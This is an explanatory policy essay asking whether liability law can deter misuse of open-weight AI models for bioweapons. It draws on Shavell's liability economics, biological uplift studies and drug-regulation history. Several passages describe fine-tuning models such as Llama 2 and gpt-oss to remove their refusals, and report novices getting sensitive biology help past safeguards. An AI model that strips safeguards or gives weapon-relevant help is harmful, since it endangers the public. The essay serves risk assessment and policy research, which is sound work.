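# Why liability law alone may not deter misuse of open-weight models for bioweapons

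## What are open-weight models, and how is liability meant to deter harm?

People harmed through an AI model can sue the company that developed it, and a disaster would damage that company's reputation. Some people in the debate over AI policy think the fear of lawsuits and disgrace is enough to make developers prevent the worst misuse, such as using a model to help make a biological weapon. That view is hardest to defend for open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter, because their developers give up much of the control that other AI companies keep over their users.

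The idea that liability can deter harm has serious support. Axios, in *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (August 2026), described the prospect of paying for harm as possibly one of the strongest incentives to prevent it. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil, in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), ranked liability above both detailed safety rules and government approval of new models. His best argument is that developers have little commercial reason to protect bystanders unless the law makes them pay for the harm. A customer harmed by an AI product can switch to a competitor, but a bystander has no purchase to withhold. Most victims of a biological attack would be bystanders. Yet the Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design would make a developer pay when an AI system acts wrongfully and its user is innocent, so it would not cover cases where the user intends to kill.

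### Open and closed models

The AI models discussed here are very large files of numbers, called weights. Developers train a model by running it on huge amounts of text and other data and gradually adjusting the weights to improve its output. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private. Users send requests to the developer's own service, where it can monitor them, refuse some and cut off accounts. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights. Many people call such models "open source", although the developer may keep the training data private. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI, open-weight models catch up with closed ones in only a few months.

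Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, add filters that screen inputs and outputs, and monitor accounts for signs of abuse. Fine-tuning is further training that changes how an existing model behaves. A hospital might fine-tune a model on its own record-keeping style. A malicious user can also fine-tune a model to weaken its refusals, and the developer can no longer prevent this once the weights are public.

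Publishing weights also has substantial benefits. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, noted in a 2024 report that open release brings less wealthy researchers into the field, reduces a few large companies' control of the market and lets people use a model without sharing their data with anyone. The report also listed national security risks and a lack of clear accountability among the possible drawbacks.

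A model's danger depends on its uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with it than with other available sources, such as the internet. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI checked whether the model was substantially more dangerous than those already available, and concluded that it was not. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* points out that the baseline for this comparison keeps changing, since every release adds to what is already available. Within weeks, the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations.

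### The law that makes injurers pay

Tort law lets injured people sue those who wrongfully harmed them for money, called damages. In the United States, judges have made most of this law case by case, each state has its own version, and legislatures can change it. As van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, a company owes a duty of reasonable care to everyone whom its activities foreseeably put at risk, even if they have no contract with it. An injured person can therefore sue an AI developer even if they never used its model.

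Under negligence law, people are liable only for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, as when a driver hits a cyclist while texting. Judges and juries decide what care was reasonable, and they give weight to safety statutes and industry customs. Under strict liability, people are liable for harm they cause even if they took reasonable care. For example, a firm that stores explosives in a town must pay for the damage from a blast even if it followed every precaution.

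Courts apply strict liability to only a few activities, and they generally require that the activity be both dangerous and uncommon. In *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, the Harvard legal economist Steven Shavell criticizes the second requirement because it exempts common activities no matter how dangerous they are. Building the most capable AI models is uncommon and arguably dangerous, and van der Merwe and colleagues think it could conceivably qualify. They also give two reasons for doubt. Courts are slow to add activities to the list, and they typically refuse to hold the maker of a dangerous object strictly liable after it has left the maker's hands. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely under current law to hold AI makers strictly liable, at least if they regard AI as socially useful. Without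 strict liability, plaintiffs would have to show that the company was negligent in how it tested, released, monitored or safeguarded its model.

Product liability rules make sellers and distributors pay for harm from defective products. For example, a family whose new heater catches fire because of bad wiring can sue the manufacturer. In most states, these rules mix elements of strict liability with tests that resemble negligence, though lawyers often describe them simply as strict. Whether software on its own counts as a product remains unsettled.

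If someone used a model to make a biological weapon and attacked people with it, the immediate wrongdoer would be the attacker. Lawyers call it third-party misuse when someone uses a company's product to commit a crime against others. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a company that releases a powerful system without checking how criminals might use it and without reasonably effective safeguards. A criminal then uses the system to write a computer worm that he could not have produced otherwise, and the worm does millions of dollars of damage. They find it plausible that the company is liable under existing law. The victims would still have to establish proximate cause, which means showing that the harm was closely enough connected to the company's conduct. A stranger's crime can break that connection if the company could not have foreseen it.

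All of these rules operate after someone has been hurt. Ex ante regulation applies before harm occurs, as when a drug company may not sell a new prescription medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration has approved it. For AI, such regulation might require a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities or obtain a licence before release.

### How the threat of paying produces care

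The economic case for liability starts from the fact that safety costs money. Let x be what a firm spends on care, p(x) the chance of a disaster when it spends that much, and H the harm that the disaster would do. More care makes disaster less likely, with diminishing returns. Society wants the level of care that minimises

x + p(x)H,

the cost of the precautions plus the harm to be expected in spite of them. Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, illustrates this with an accident that would do harm of 100. The first five columns below give his figures; the last applies the same figures to a firm that has only an even chance of having to pay.

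| Care | Cost of care | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Firm's cost if half of claims succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15% | 15 | 15 | 7.5 |
| Moderate | 3 | 10% | 10 | 13 | 8 |
| High | 6 | 8% | 8 | 14 | 10 |

Moderate care is best for society. It costs 3 and reduces expected harm by 5, while high care costs another 3 and reduces expected harm by only 2 more. Under strict liability, a firm that always pays in full for the harm it causes faces exactly the costs in the "total cost to society" column, so it chooses moderate care out of self-interest. Negligence leads to the same choice if the court sets the required standard at moderate care, because a firm that meets the standard spends 3 and owes nothing, while a firm that takes no care can expect to pay 15. Under either rule, no official has to tell the firm which precautions to take. The claim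 that lawsuits will make AI developers careful rests mainly on this reasoning, which is sound if its assumptions hold.

But firms do not always pay in full. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, added two quantities to the firm's side of the calculation. Call q the chance that a successful claim follows the harm, and A the most that the firm can pay, including any insurance. (Shavell's own q is the chance of a suit; the broader reading also allows for suits that fail.) A firm under strict liability then minimises

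x + p(x) · q · min(H, A),

where min(H, A) is whichever of the two amounts is smaller. The firm's aim matches society's only if q is 1 and A is at least H. If either condition fails, the firm underestimates nothing and breaks no rule, yet it spends too little, because part of the harm never reaches its accounts. In the table's last column q is one half, and the firm's cheapest choice has moved from moderate care to none. A firm certain to lose in court but able to pay only 50 would make the same choice.

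Society should keep adding precautions until one more dollar of care removes just one dollar of expected harm. The firm stops sooner, when one more dollar of care removes just one dollar of its own expected payments. Economists call an injurer judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages a court would award. Harm beyond such a firm's total assets, A, does not affect how much care it takes, so it takes the same precautions against a disaster that would cost twice its assets as against one that would cost a thousand times as much.

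When q is low, courts can partly compensate by awarding punitive damages, which are damages above the victim's loss, meant to punish and deter. In the survey *Liability for Accidents*, Shavell (2005) shows that if an injurer pays only with probability q, raising the award to H divided by q restores the right incentive. An injurer caught one time in ten would owe ten times the harm. This works only if the injurer can pay the larger award, so it fails when q is low and the harm already exceeds the injurer's assets, A.

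Negligence is more robust than the formula suggests. A firm owes nothing if it meets the required standard of care but owes the entire harm if it falls just short, so even a weakened threat of liability can be enough to make it comply. With the figures in the table, a firm under a perfectly working negligence rule would still choose moderate care until q times what it could pay fell below 20, a fifth of the harm. This supports the claim under test, although it depends on courts knowing what the right precautions are.

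Deterrence also depends on whether courts examine the relevant precautions. In negligence cases, they usually consider how carefully the defendant carried out an activity and seldom whether the activity was worth its risks. Weil expects courts in AI cases to ask whether a company followed established safety practices, but probably not whether it should have built such a system at all. An open-weight developer's most important safety decision may be whether to publish the weights, and it is uncertain whether a court would treat that decision as a question of how carefully the developer acted or of whether the activity was worth its risks.

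A reputational penalty is what a firm loses in sales, staff, funding and market value after misconduct, beyond fines and damages. It adds to the firm's cost of a disaster and can arise even when nobody sues, provided that customers and investors learn whose model the attacker used. However, it doesn't raise the maximum a firm can lose, because once damages have bankrupted a company, it has no market value left to lose.

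### When regulation does better than lawsuits

In a less technical companion article, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) generalized this reasoning into four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation for a given risk. The case for regulation is stronger when the regulator knows more about the risk than the firm does, when the firm could not pay for the harm, when the firm might not be sued, and when regulation costs less to run.

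Firms usually know more than regulators about the risks they create. In an example from Shavell's 1983 paper, no agency could know how likely a particular tree in a garden is to fall on the neighbour's garage. Regulators can know more when judging the danger takes specialised medical or ecological expertise. Weil argues that governments' limited knowledge of AI favours liability, which needs no prior agreement about how large the risks are. Van der Merwe and colleagues accept that companies will often know more than regulators, but warn against relying on each company's own estimate, because the developers most eager to release may be those that have most underrated the danger. For biological weapons, the comparison has to weigh what the developer knows about its model against what public authorities know about the weapons.

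The conditions about payment and escape correspond to A and q. Shavell's examples of harm too large for an injurer to pay for include collapsing dams, nuclear accidents and the mass use of drugs with harmful side effects. Injurers avoid being sued when nobody can trace the harm to its source, when it appears only after many years, or when it is spread across so many victims that none finds it worthwhile to sue.

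Liability is generally cheaper to administer than regulation, because courts act only after harm has occurred, while inspectors must be paid every year. The advantage is greatest for unlikely harms. Lawsuits themselves are expensive, though: Shavell cites estimates that running the US liability system costs a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. Courts also make mistakes, and Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, treat the resulting uncertainty as a harm in itself, because it can deter firms from useful work. They argue that society can then be better off with safety standards set in advance and lighter or no liability for firms that comply. Their argument has some force for open-weight models, because much of the benefit goes to people who pay the developer nothing.

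Most risky activities meet some but not all of the four conditions. In Shavell's model, when the threat of suit is somewhat weakened, the best policy combines regulation with liability. The regulator sets a lower minimum standard than it would need without lawsuits, and liability induces the more dangerous firms to exceed it. In his numerical example, harms range from $10,000 to $100,000, and liability alone does better than regulation alone when firms can pay up to $70,000 and face suit 65% of the time. When they can pay up to $60,000 and face suit half the time, regulation does better, and adding liability doesn't change any firm's behaviour.

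## How much could an open-weight model help someone make a biological weapon?

Liability has something to deter only if publishing a model makes an attack more likely. In Shavell's terms, the release must raise p, the chance of a disaster. Even a small increase can matter. To use invented figures, if a release raised the chance of an attack by one in ten thousand, and the attack would do a trillion dollars of harm, the release would have an expected cost of $100 million. Nobody can measure such a probability directly, so researchers measure uplift, which is how much AI models help people with tasks that resemble parts of making a weapon. Ideally, they compare people who have the models with people who have only the internet.

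### The first tests of open-weight models

In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) gave 17 people one to three hours to find out how to obtain a virus that had caused a historical pandemic. The participants ranged from complete non-experts to graduate students in biology. The organisers told them to say openly that they wanted the virus as a weapon, and to question two versions of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. The version Meta had released almost always refused, while one that outside developers had altered to remove the refusals nearly always tried to help. None of the 17 gathered enough information to obtain the virus, although one came very close.

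Gopal and colleagues concluded that publishing the weights of more capable models would give more people the ability to acquire biological weapons, and they proposed making developers liable for the resulting catastrophes. Their experiment is good evidence that an open-weight model's refusals can be removed. But it can't show how much the model helped beyond web search, because every participant could use both and there was no internet-only group for comparison. Gopal and colleagues acknowledged that published sources already contained much of the information participants were looking for.

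OpenAI ran a harder test before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) examined how dangerous a skilled, well-funded attacker could make the model, and whether it would then be more dangerous than what attackers could already get. They trained a copy to stop refusing requests and to be as capable as possible in biology, assuming an attacker might spend millions of dollars on computing. They then compared it with o3, a leading closed OpenAI model at the time, and with open-weight models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

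On OpenAI's four biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the other three. But on tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek's model. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" level, at which a model gives novices meaningful extra help towards creating a known biological threat. On most of OpenAI's tests, at least one rival open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss as released. Wallace and colleagues therefore expected the release to add only slightly, if at all, to the biological capability of open-weight models, which contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

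Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival models the same extra training, so they underestimated what an attacker could get out of those models. Correcting for this would probably make gpt-oss look like an even smaller advance. A more serious limit is that the finding applied to one model at one time. OpenAI was already treating a newer closed model, ChatGPT Agent, as High capability in biology, and an open-weight model that capable could not have passed by comparison with o3. The tests also measured only what the models could do on a computer.

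### Novices at a desk and in a laboratory

Two studies published in February 2026 included the internet-only group that the 2023 experiment lacked, and their results point in different directions.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes a study run mainly by researchers at SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that evaluates AI models. They gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve in writing or on a computer, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants had no scientific background and did some tasks with AI and others with only the internet. The other 47 had scientific backgrounds and could program, and each typically did one long task, either with AI or with only the internet.

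AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but 17% is only about three and a half times 5%, so their figure seems to be an odds ratio. The novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four question sets that experts had also answered, though the comparison somewhat favors the novices because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The study also had few participants, they knew which condition they were in, and some of the questions were available online. Still, these weaknesses are unlikely to fully explain such a large effect, and almost 90% of the participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards.

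The second study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), reports a randomised trial in a working laboratory by Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent eight weeks on five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

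Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. The researchers had named this in advance as their main outcome, and it gives no sign that AI helped.

Some of the secondary results were more favourable to AI. The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant. The closest to significance was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. People with AI also tended to get further through tasks they never finished. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI reduced the chance of success, to 2.62.

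So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. When planning it, the researchers assumed that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. At the actual completion rates, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The trial is still evidence against very large effects, at least for these models and these users. A real attacker would also have to acquire materials, equip a laboratory and join the separate tasks into one project, none of which the participants had to do.

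### Why good answers do not guarantee good laboratory work

*AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that o3 scored 43.8% on a written test of troubleshooting in virology, while expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. Yet in the trial, novices who could consult o3 and rival models every day for eight weeks completed the core tasks no more often than novices who could not.

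Part of the explanation is that experts write the test questions, in precise technical language and with the relevant facts included. A novice whose experiment has failed must notice that something is wrong, work out which details matter, and judge whether the model's advice makes sense. Hong and colleagues suggest that many participants could not do this. Four in ten participants with AI access never uploaded a picture for a model to examine, and people who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem in desk-based tasks, where models working alone often outscored the novices using them.

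Manual skill explains the rest. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people learn by practice and find hard to put into words, such as how to keep a sample free of contamination or tell by eye whether cells are healthy. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which makes sense if they mostly needed to watch somebody do the work. In May 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, still regarded the gap between AI's abilities on a computer and physical laboratory work as a significant constraint (*AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026*).

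How much protection the need for tacit knowledge provides is disputed. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) draws on the laboratory experience of SecureBio's scientists to argue that policymakers rely on this barrier too heavily, because the simplest kinds of misuse would need only basic skills. The trial's results partly support each view. More than half of the novices without AI learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because it depends on tacit knowledge, but only nine of the 153 participants completed the core tasks.

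### Why the trial does not settle the matter for newer models

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues at SecureBio and the research institute RAND re-examined the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks and found that poor manual skill was not the only obstacle. If it were, better models would make little difference. They concentrated on one task that began with planning, which participants could do entirely on a computer. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people with AI who got that far chose the right materials, but only 12 succeeded at the task, so most failures seemed to happen during the lab work.

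The notebooks show that many participants had requested both right and wrong materials and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 31 of the 60 were following a plan that could not have worked, and the transcripts show that the models often gave bad advice. Of the 29 with a workable plan, 12 (41%) succeeded, about twice the rate that the original count implied. People who planned well may also have been more skilled in the laboratory, so the others might not have reached 41% even with a good plan. Still, much of the failure came from errors in reasoning, the area where AI models have improved fastest.

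Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly worded questions much better. They infer that a new trial could find more uplift. That prediction is reasonable, but confirming it would take another laboratory trial, because the researchers re-examined the advice and did not give newer models to new participants.

Test scores have kept rising. In April 2026, SecureBio tested two unreleased versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with their biological filters off. They scored higher than every human expert on its written tests, though results were less conclusive on multi-step tasks. SecureBio's public dashboard, launched in 2026, shows leading models scoring above the expert level, with scores still rising. Given the laboratory trial's results, these scores are weak evidence of what a novice could do in a lab, but they are better evidence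 that models are giving bad advice less often than they did in 2025.

Much of the case for concern comes from one organisation, SecureBio, whose purpose is to reduce biological risk. Its staff took part in the 2023 experiment and the study of desk-based tasks, and they co-wrote the reanalysis. The laboratory trial had funding from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, but the funders had no authority over its design. The trial's main outcome deserves extra weight because the researchers registered it before they began.

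Both 2026 studies recruited novices. AI might help a trained biologist more, because they can spot a wrong answer and already have the manual skills, or it might add little to what they know. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, in which scientists had used its Claude chatbot for worrying biological research and the company had blocked them. The cases suggest that any estimate of the risk should include trained people, though they don't establish how much Claude helped or that anyone meant to build a weapon. Anthropic could find these scientists only because they were using its own service.

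### How soon open-weight models catch up

Most of this evidence comes from closed models, so how well it applies to open-weight models depends on how far they lag behind closed ones. Several groups have tried to measure that lag.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score on a general performance index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On December 3, 2026, the gap was 93 days for the best open-weight model overall, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and 177 days for the best American one, Amazon's Ergo. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites an average gap of about four months on the research group Epoch AI's own index, and Mozilla got 4.4 months from data on the length of tasks that models can complete.

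The gap depends on the subject. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Epoch AI's Barry, reports a longer gap in cybersecurity than the general indexes show. None of these figures is specific to biology, where the gap could be longer if open-weight developers leave sensitive material out of their training data, or shorter if they invest in scientific uses. The comparisons also exclude any stronger models that closed developers have not released.

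Even if the longer estimates of the delay are right, an attacker choosing an open-weight model today would probably get better advice than the participants in the laboratory trial did. The newest models in that trial came out in August 2025. By Raschka's measure, the best open-weight model now matches closed models from the beginning of September 2026, a year later. If the delay in biology were the same as in cybersecurity, the best open-weight models would be about as capable as the leading closed models of last spring, around the time SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 outscored every expert on its written tests.

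The gpt-oss study is less reassuring for the same reason. It used o3 as its standard of comparison, and the best open-weight models are now well ahead of o3 in general ability. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High in mid-2025, so some open-weight models have likely reached the level at which OpenAI would apply its stricter precautions to its own models. This inference rests on general scores and OpenAI's own threshold, and it does not prove that any open-weight model would enable a novice to build a weapon.

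### A prediction about the first attack

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which Stephen Casper and colleagues published in October 2026 through Harvard's Belfer Center, reports that both AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes treat a major AI-assisted attack as a credible concern. The paper covers biological, chemical and cyber attacks, and ends with nine falsifiable predictions.

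Casper told Pazzanese (2026), in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, that he and his co-authors expect that the model behind a very large attack will probably be either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards. They count an attack as major if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than a billion dollars of damage, thresholds they took from existing AI laws.

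This is an informed judgement, with no estimate of how likely such an attack is. It applies to poorly guarded closed models as well as open-weight ones, and only closed models with good safeguards are considered unlikely sources. Recent tests of refusals make that distinction plausible. In SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, the most cautious model refused almost all the questions about dangerous biology, while the best open-weight model refused fewer than half, even before anyone had tried to alter it. Closed models are only about four months ahead in general ability, so if a closed developer refuses to give dangerous help, an open-weight model may be able to provide it little more than four months later.

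## What made medicines safer: lawsuits or regulators?

If open-weight models soon give help that closed developers refuse, it matters a lot what makes companies careful before an attack. Medicines offer a long record to learn from. American drug makers faced lawsuits and damage to their reputations well before 1938, when they first had to show that new drugs were safe. Only since 1962 have they also had to prove that new drugs work. In the best-known cases, regulators did more than lawsuits to prevent harm, though lawsuits did more to expose what regulators had missed and make companies pay for it. But these cases are a biased sample because they leave out dangerous drugs that manufacturers quietly dropped for fear of being sued.

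### A poison that was legal to sell

Sulfanilamide, an early treatment for bacterial infections, was safe as a tablet or powder. In June 1937 a salesman for S.E. Massengill, a Tennessee drug company, reported that customers wanted a liquid version. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) recounts how the company's chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. The company's laboratory checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody checked whether it was poisonous. Massengill sent out 633 shipments of the mixture as Elixir Sulfanilamide. That autumn the elixir killed more than 100 people in 15 states, many of them children with sore throats.

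Drug makers already faced both of the pressures that are supposed to restrain AI developers. Ballentine notes that selling toxic drugs was legal but bad for business and could damage a firm's reputation. A few animal tests or a look through the medical journals would have revealed the danger at little cost. Massengill's owner said that the company could not have foreseen the deaths and denied any responsibility for them. The economic case for liability assumes that a firm has some idea of p, the chance of a disaster. Massengill never investigated, so it had no estimate of p, and the threat of paying damages could not lead it to take more care.

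The legal penalty was small. The only federal charge available was misbranding, because the word "elixir" falsely implied that the product contained alcohol. Had Massengill called it a "solution", the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could not have seized it. WorldHistory.us' *Origin of U.S. Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* gives the fine as $16,800 and cites a *Time* report that families had collected more than $150,000 in damages by October 1938. If those figures are right, the fine and damages together came to roughly $1,600 for each death.

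The FDA prevented many more deaths by getting the medicine back. It assigned nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to trace it through order slips, sales records and interviews with salesmen, and they and local officials recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. A developer that publishes a model's weights has no comparable way to recall them.

A bill to strengthen drug regulation had been stuck in Congress for five years, according to *Part II*, an official FDA history. Congress passed it after the deaths, and President Roosevelt signed it in June 1938. Companies now had to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before they could sell it. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* describes how the agency moved from mostly confiscating bad products to increasingly judging new ones before they were sold.

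Thalidomide tested the new system. The West German company Grünenthal began selling it as a sedative in 1957, and pregnant women in dozens of countries took it for morning sickness. About 10,000 children were born with severe malformations. An American company applied to sell the drug in 1960, but Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, found the safety evidence inadequate and was still asking for more when Grünenthal withdrew the drug in November 1961. The American company had already given samples to more than 1,000 doctors, and the FDA later counted 17 affected births.

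West German families harmed by thalidomide could sue too, and its maker, Grünenthal, agreed in 1970 to pay 100 million marks. The threat of damages had not kept the drug off the West German market, but the American approval requirement kept it from going on sale in the United States. Luck also played a part, because the early worries of Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, concerned nerve damage rather than birth defects, and a less stubborn reviewer might have approved it.

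Congress responded in 1962 with a law requiring companies to prove with well-controlled trials that a drug works. This is partly a safety rule, since no side effect is worth tolerating in a drug that does nothing. But the economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching the market each year had fallen by more than half, and he blamed the law. Other researchers dispute how much of the fall it caused, but any approval system will delay or block some useful products.

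### What lawsuits added after approval

Regulators can approve a drug without catching all its risks. The FDA approved Vioxx, a painkiller made by Merck, in 1999. The next year, a Merck trial of about 8,000 patients found roughly four times as many heart attacks among people taking Vioxx as among those taking naproxen, an older drug. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart, and the label carried no prominent warning about the result until 2002. A later trial found that Vioxx about doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes compared with a placebo. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after some 20 million Americans had taken it.

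Merck won most of the cases that went to a jury, but in 2007 it agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the roughly 27,000 lawsuits. The litigation revealed internal documents showing that Merck's own scientists had worried about the heart risk years earlier. It is harder to show that the lawsuits made patients safer, since Merck withdrew the drug because of trial data and most of the suits came afterwards. Their main deterrent effect would have been on other companies, where it is hard to measure.

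In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court considered whether a patient could sue a drug manufacturer over a warning label that the FDA had approved. Diana Levine, a musician, lost part of her arm after a clinician injected Wyeth's anti-nausea drug Phenergan in a way that let it enter an artery. The label warned about this danger but did not forbid that method of injection. Wyeth argued that a state jury could not demand a stronger warning than the one the FDA had approved. The Court rejected this argument six to three. It reasoned that manufacturers know more about their drugs than the FDA does, that they remain responsible for their labels after approval, and that the agency has too few staff to monitor 11,000 drugs.

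This is close to the combination of regulation and liability that works best in Shavell's model. Wyeth could have strengthened its warning without waiting for permission, and the trial record included at least 20 earlier cases in which an injection of the drug had led to gangrene and amputation. Two years later, in *PLIVA v. Mensing*, the Court barred similar claims against makers of generic drugs, because federal law requires them to copy the brand-name label. Lawsuits over warnings therefore depend on whether the defendant could have changed the warning.

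### When lawsuits drove vaccines away

In early 1976 an outbreak of swine flu at a New Jersey army base raised fears of a pandemic, and President Ford proposed vaccinating the whole country. Insurers refused to cover the manufacturers. Tens of millions of people would receive a new vaccine, some would fall ill by coincidence, and defending even hopeless lawsuits would be expensive. The manufacturers would not supply the vaccine without protection, so in August Congress passed a law that made the federal government the defendant in their place. The government could still recover its costs from a manufacturer that had been negligent.

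More than 40 million people received the vaccine before officials stopped the programme in December. The pandemic never came, and the vaccine appeared to cause about one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, for every 100,000 people vaccinated. As the insurers had expected, people filed claims, about 4,000 in all, and the government paid out tens of millions of dollars.

Routine childhood vaccines faced a similar problem a few years later. Parents blamed the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough for brain damage, a link that later research largely failed to support. The Supreme Court described the consequences in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011). Lawsuits over the vaccine rose from nine in total between 1978 and 1981 to more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers left the market, and the third estimated that its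 potential liability was 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine.

Congress created a no-fault compensation scheme for vaccine injuries in 1986. A tax on each dose pays for it, and families can claim without proving that anyone was careless or that the vaccine was defective. If the injury is on an official list and the symptoms appeared within a set time, they also do not have to prove that the vaccine caused it. Families must use the scheme before suing a manufacturer, and the law limits what they can sue for afterwards. The law also requires doctors and nurses to record each vaccine's lot number and to report certain illnesses that follow vaccination.

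Liability drove out a useful product here partly because the manufacturers faced the cost of every alleged injury but received little of the benefit. A vaccinated child also protects classmates, who pay the manufacturer nothing. Very heavy liability could stop developers from releasing some worthwhile open-weight models for the same reason.

Vaccines also suggest that strong regulation can achieve much of the improvement in safety without lawsuits. In the 1990s, American doctors switched to a whooping cough vaccine with fewer side effects, even though manufacturers by then had broad legal protection. Justice Sotomayor, dissenting in *Bruesewitz*, warned that without lawsuits over poor designs, nobody would make companies keep improving their vaccines. The switch is one counterexample, though it followed years of litigation over the older vaccine.

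### Opioids and the duty to notice misuse

Prescription opioids are the closest parallel to AI misuse, because much of the harm came through diversion, the illegal use of drugs made for patients. The wider opioid epidemic has killed more than 900,000 Americans since 1999, according to *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma set to dissolve* (Mulvihill, 2026).

Long before the lawsuits, federal law made companies watch for diversion. Manufacturers, distributors, pharmacies and doctors must all register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), and manufacturers and distributors may sell only to others on the register. According to Judge Keenan (2025) in *City of Huntington, West Virginia v. Amerisourcebergen Drug Corporation*, distributors must run a system that detects orders of unusual size, pattern or frequency, and must report these orders to the DEA. They may not ship a suspicious order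 unless they investigate it and find that diversion is unlikely.

The three largest distributors, with about 90% of the market, set a monthly limit for each pharmacy. AmerisourceBergen's was three times the pharmacy's average over the previous four months. The distributors often raised a pharmacy's limit when it came close to reaching it. Between 2007 and 2011, AmerisourceBergen logged 775 orders above the limit from one pharmacy in Cabell County, West Virginia, and reported 16 to the DEA. Two local doctors prescribed more than 24 million doses between them before losing their licences, and the distributors had access to data that would have shown this prescribing. The DEA could not watch everyone, so it relied on companies to police customers whose orders earned them money.

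Cabell County and the city of Huntington sued opioid distributors in 2017 for creating a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, such as public health. They sought $2.5 billion for treatment and prevention. The trial judge ruled for the distributors in 2022, partly because the actions of doctors, pharmacists and people who diverted the drugs came between the shipments and the harm. In October 2025 a federal appeals court overturned that judgment and sent the case back. The court held that the trial judge had misread the distributors' duties and that this mistake had also affected his analysis of causation. Because the distributors had a legal duty to look for diversion, it was harder for them to blame it on others. The decision did not find them liable, however, and Oklahoma's supreme court had rejected a nuisance claim against opioid manufacturers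 in 2021.

Most companies settled. National Opioid Settlement (2024), the official website for the agreements, lists up to $21 billion from the three distributors, $5 billion from Johnson & Johnson and about $13 billion from the pharmacy chains CVS, Walgreens and Walmart. Mulvihill puts the total for all opioid settlements at more than $50 billion. The distributors also agreed to set up a shared clearinghouse, so that each must consider what the others ship to the same pharmacy. Federal cases continued into 2026, when CVS agreed to pay $315 million, according to PBS News' *CVS agrees to pay $315 million to settle Justice Department case* (2026). Walmart settled a nearly six-year-old federal suit for $50 million, according to Law360's *Walmart Pays $50M To End DOJ's Suit Over Opioid Crisis*.

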